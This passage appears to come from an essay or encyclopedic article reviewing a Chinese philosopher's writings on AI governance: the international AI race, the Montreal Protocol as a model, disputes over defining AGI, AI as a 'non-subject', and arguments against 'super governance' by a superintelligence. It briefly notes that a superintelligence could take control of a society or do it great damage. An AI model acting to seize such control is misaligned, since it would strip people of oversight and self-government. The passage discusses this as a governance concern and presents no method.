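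The race can continue even if both countries have the will to control AI. Each might gladly give up some growth for more control, but a country that does so alone loses the growth and still has to live with its rival's AI. The man with the phone has a much easier choice, because he can leave it in the kitchen without waiting for anyone else. From the outside, the race looks just as a believer in autonomous technology would expect, even though people are making choices at every step.

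This does not make control impossible. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused the hole in the ozone layer, one of Liu's examples in 2016. The treaty made it expensive to stay out by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join, and industry found affordable substitutes. A similar deal over AI would be harder to reach because countries expect to gain far more from it and can't easily check what their rivals are training. But the ozone treaty shows that Liu's two questions leave out whether those who make a sacrifice can count on others to make it too.

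Liu admits that the theory's practical recommendations may need more work. He calls the theory a Marxist view in which technology is a tool for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". This gives Chinese officials a purpose for technology, but no guidance on how to respond to a competitor that uses the same technology for a different purpose.

### From general intelligence to superintelligence

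Liu was wary of how people talked about advanced AI. *The Complex Faces of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), published in the journal Philosophical Trends, examined three kinds of talk about AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. Technical experts used the term "artificial general intelligence" without an agreed definition or measure, which Liu called a "nominalist dilemma". Promoters exaggerated what it would do for society, which helped the industry grow but also caused problems. Scholars in the humanities used predictions about it to criticise its technical and social risks. Liu told policymakers to weigh all three and find a path of development that suited China.

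The warning about definitions matters in practice. If a law applies only to "general" AI and nobody can say which systems are general, a company can tell investors that its product is general and tell regulators that it is narrow. But a government can avoid this problem by regulating particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, without defining general intelligence.

In 2025 Liu and Sun Ruixuan published *Non-Subjects: Positioning and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in the journal New Economy. The title states the position that AI is not a subject, meaning a being that acts and is responsible for its actions. This is compatible with Liu's statement in the talk that machines were becoming "other" to people, because a person can experience a chatbot as somebody while the company that runs it remains responsible for what it does.

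Liu addresses extreme AI most directly in *The Super Concerns of Super Governance* (2026), written with Wang Liangjia, also of Renmin. By then Liu was affiliated with the university's AI governance institute as well as its School of Philosophy. Liu and Wang define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every respect, and "super governance" as a society that such an AI runs entirely. Super governance would rely on a social simulator, a computer model of the whole society. They argue that no such simulator could tell a society's actual state from its ideal state, or fully capture human behaviour in mathematical functions. They also think that super governance would make people's bodies and minds far more machine-like.

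The point about actual and ideal states is good. A simulator that learns from data on a city where women do most of the unpaid care of children might predict that closing the public nurseries would do little harm, because mothers would take over the work. The prediction could be correct and the policy still unjust. But the argument shows only that a superintelligent government would not be perfect. Human governments run countries with much cruder models, and a superintelligence could take control of a society, or do it great damage, without simulating it completely.

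Liu and Wang treat superintelligence as an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately pure and one-sided picture that helps people think about messier real cases. They use it as a warning, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being likely. They conclude that super governance would itself need governing, and that the key is to regulate AI developers.

Of Liu's works on AI, this one comes closest to a case for controlled development, though it doesn't propose a pause or a limit on what AI may do. In 2021 he had no solution to offer, and in the talk he left control to human will in general. By 2026 he had identified developers as the people whose choices matter most. This improves on the choice theory because developers are far fewer than users and much easier for a state to supervise, although a national regulator still has to worry about developers abroad.

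### The Fudan report

Liu also advised on Yang's report on superintelligence, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University released on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) lists him as one of nine expert advisors, separate from the 12 researchers who wrote the report. Duan Weiwen and Yan Hongxiu, who wrote *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* with Liu and Yang, were also advisors.

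The conclusions are those of Yang's team, and they conflict with Liu's published views on a central point. Yang and colleagues call the idea of AI as a tool short-sighted and somewhat harmful, because it leads people to overlook how a very powerful AI would differ from an ordinary tool. They expect superintelligence to be a new kind of agent, and they propose that humans and robots make ethical contracts, with humans keeping the final decision when a conflict arises. Liu also wants humans to have the final decision, but he describes his own theory as one in which technology is a tool, and the idea of making a contract with something that is not a subject fits poorly with that theory.
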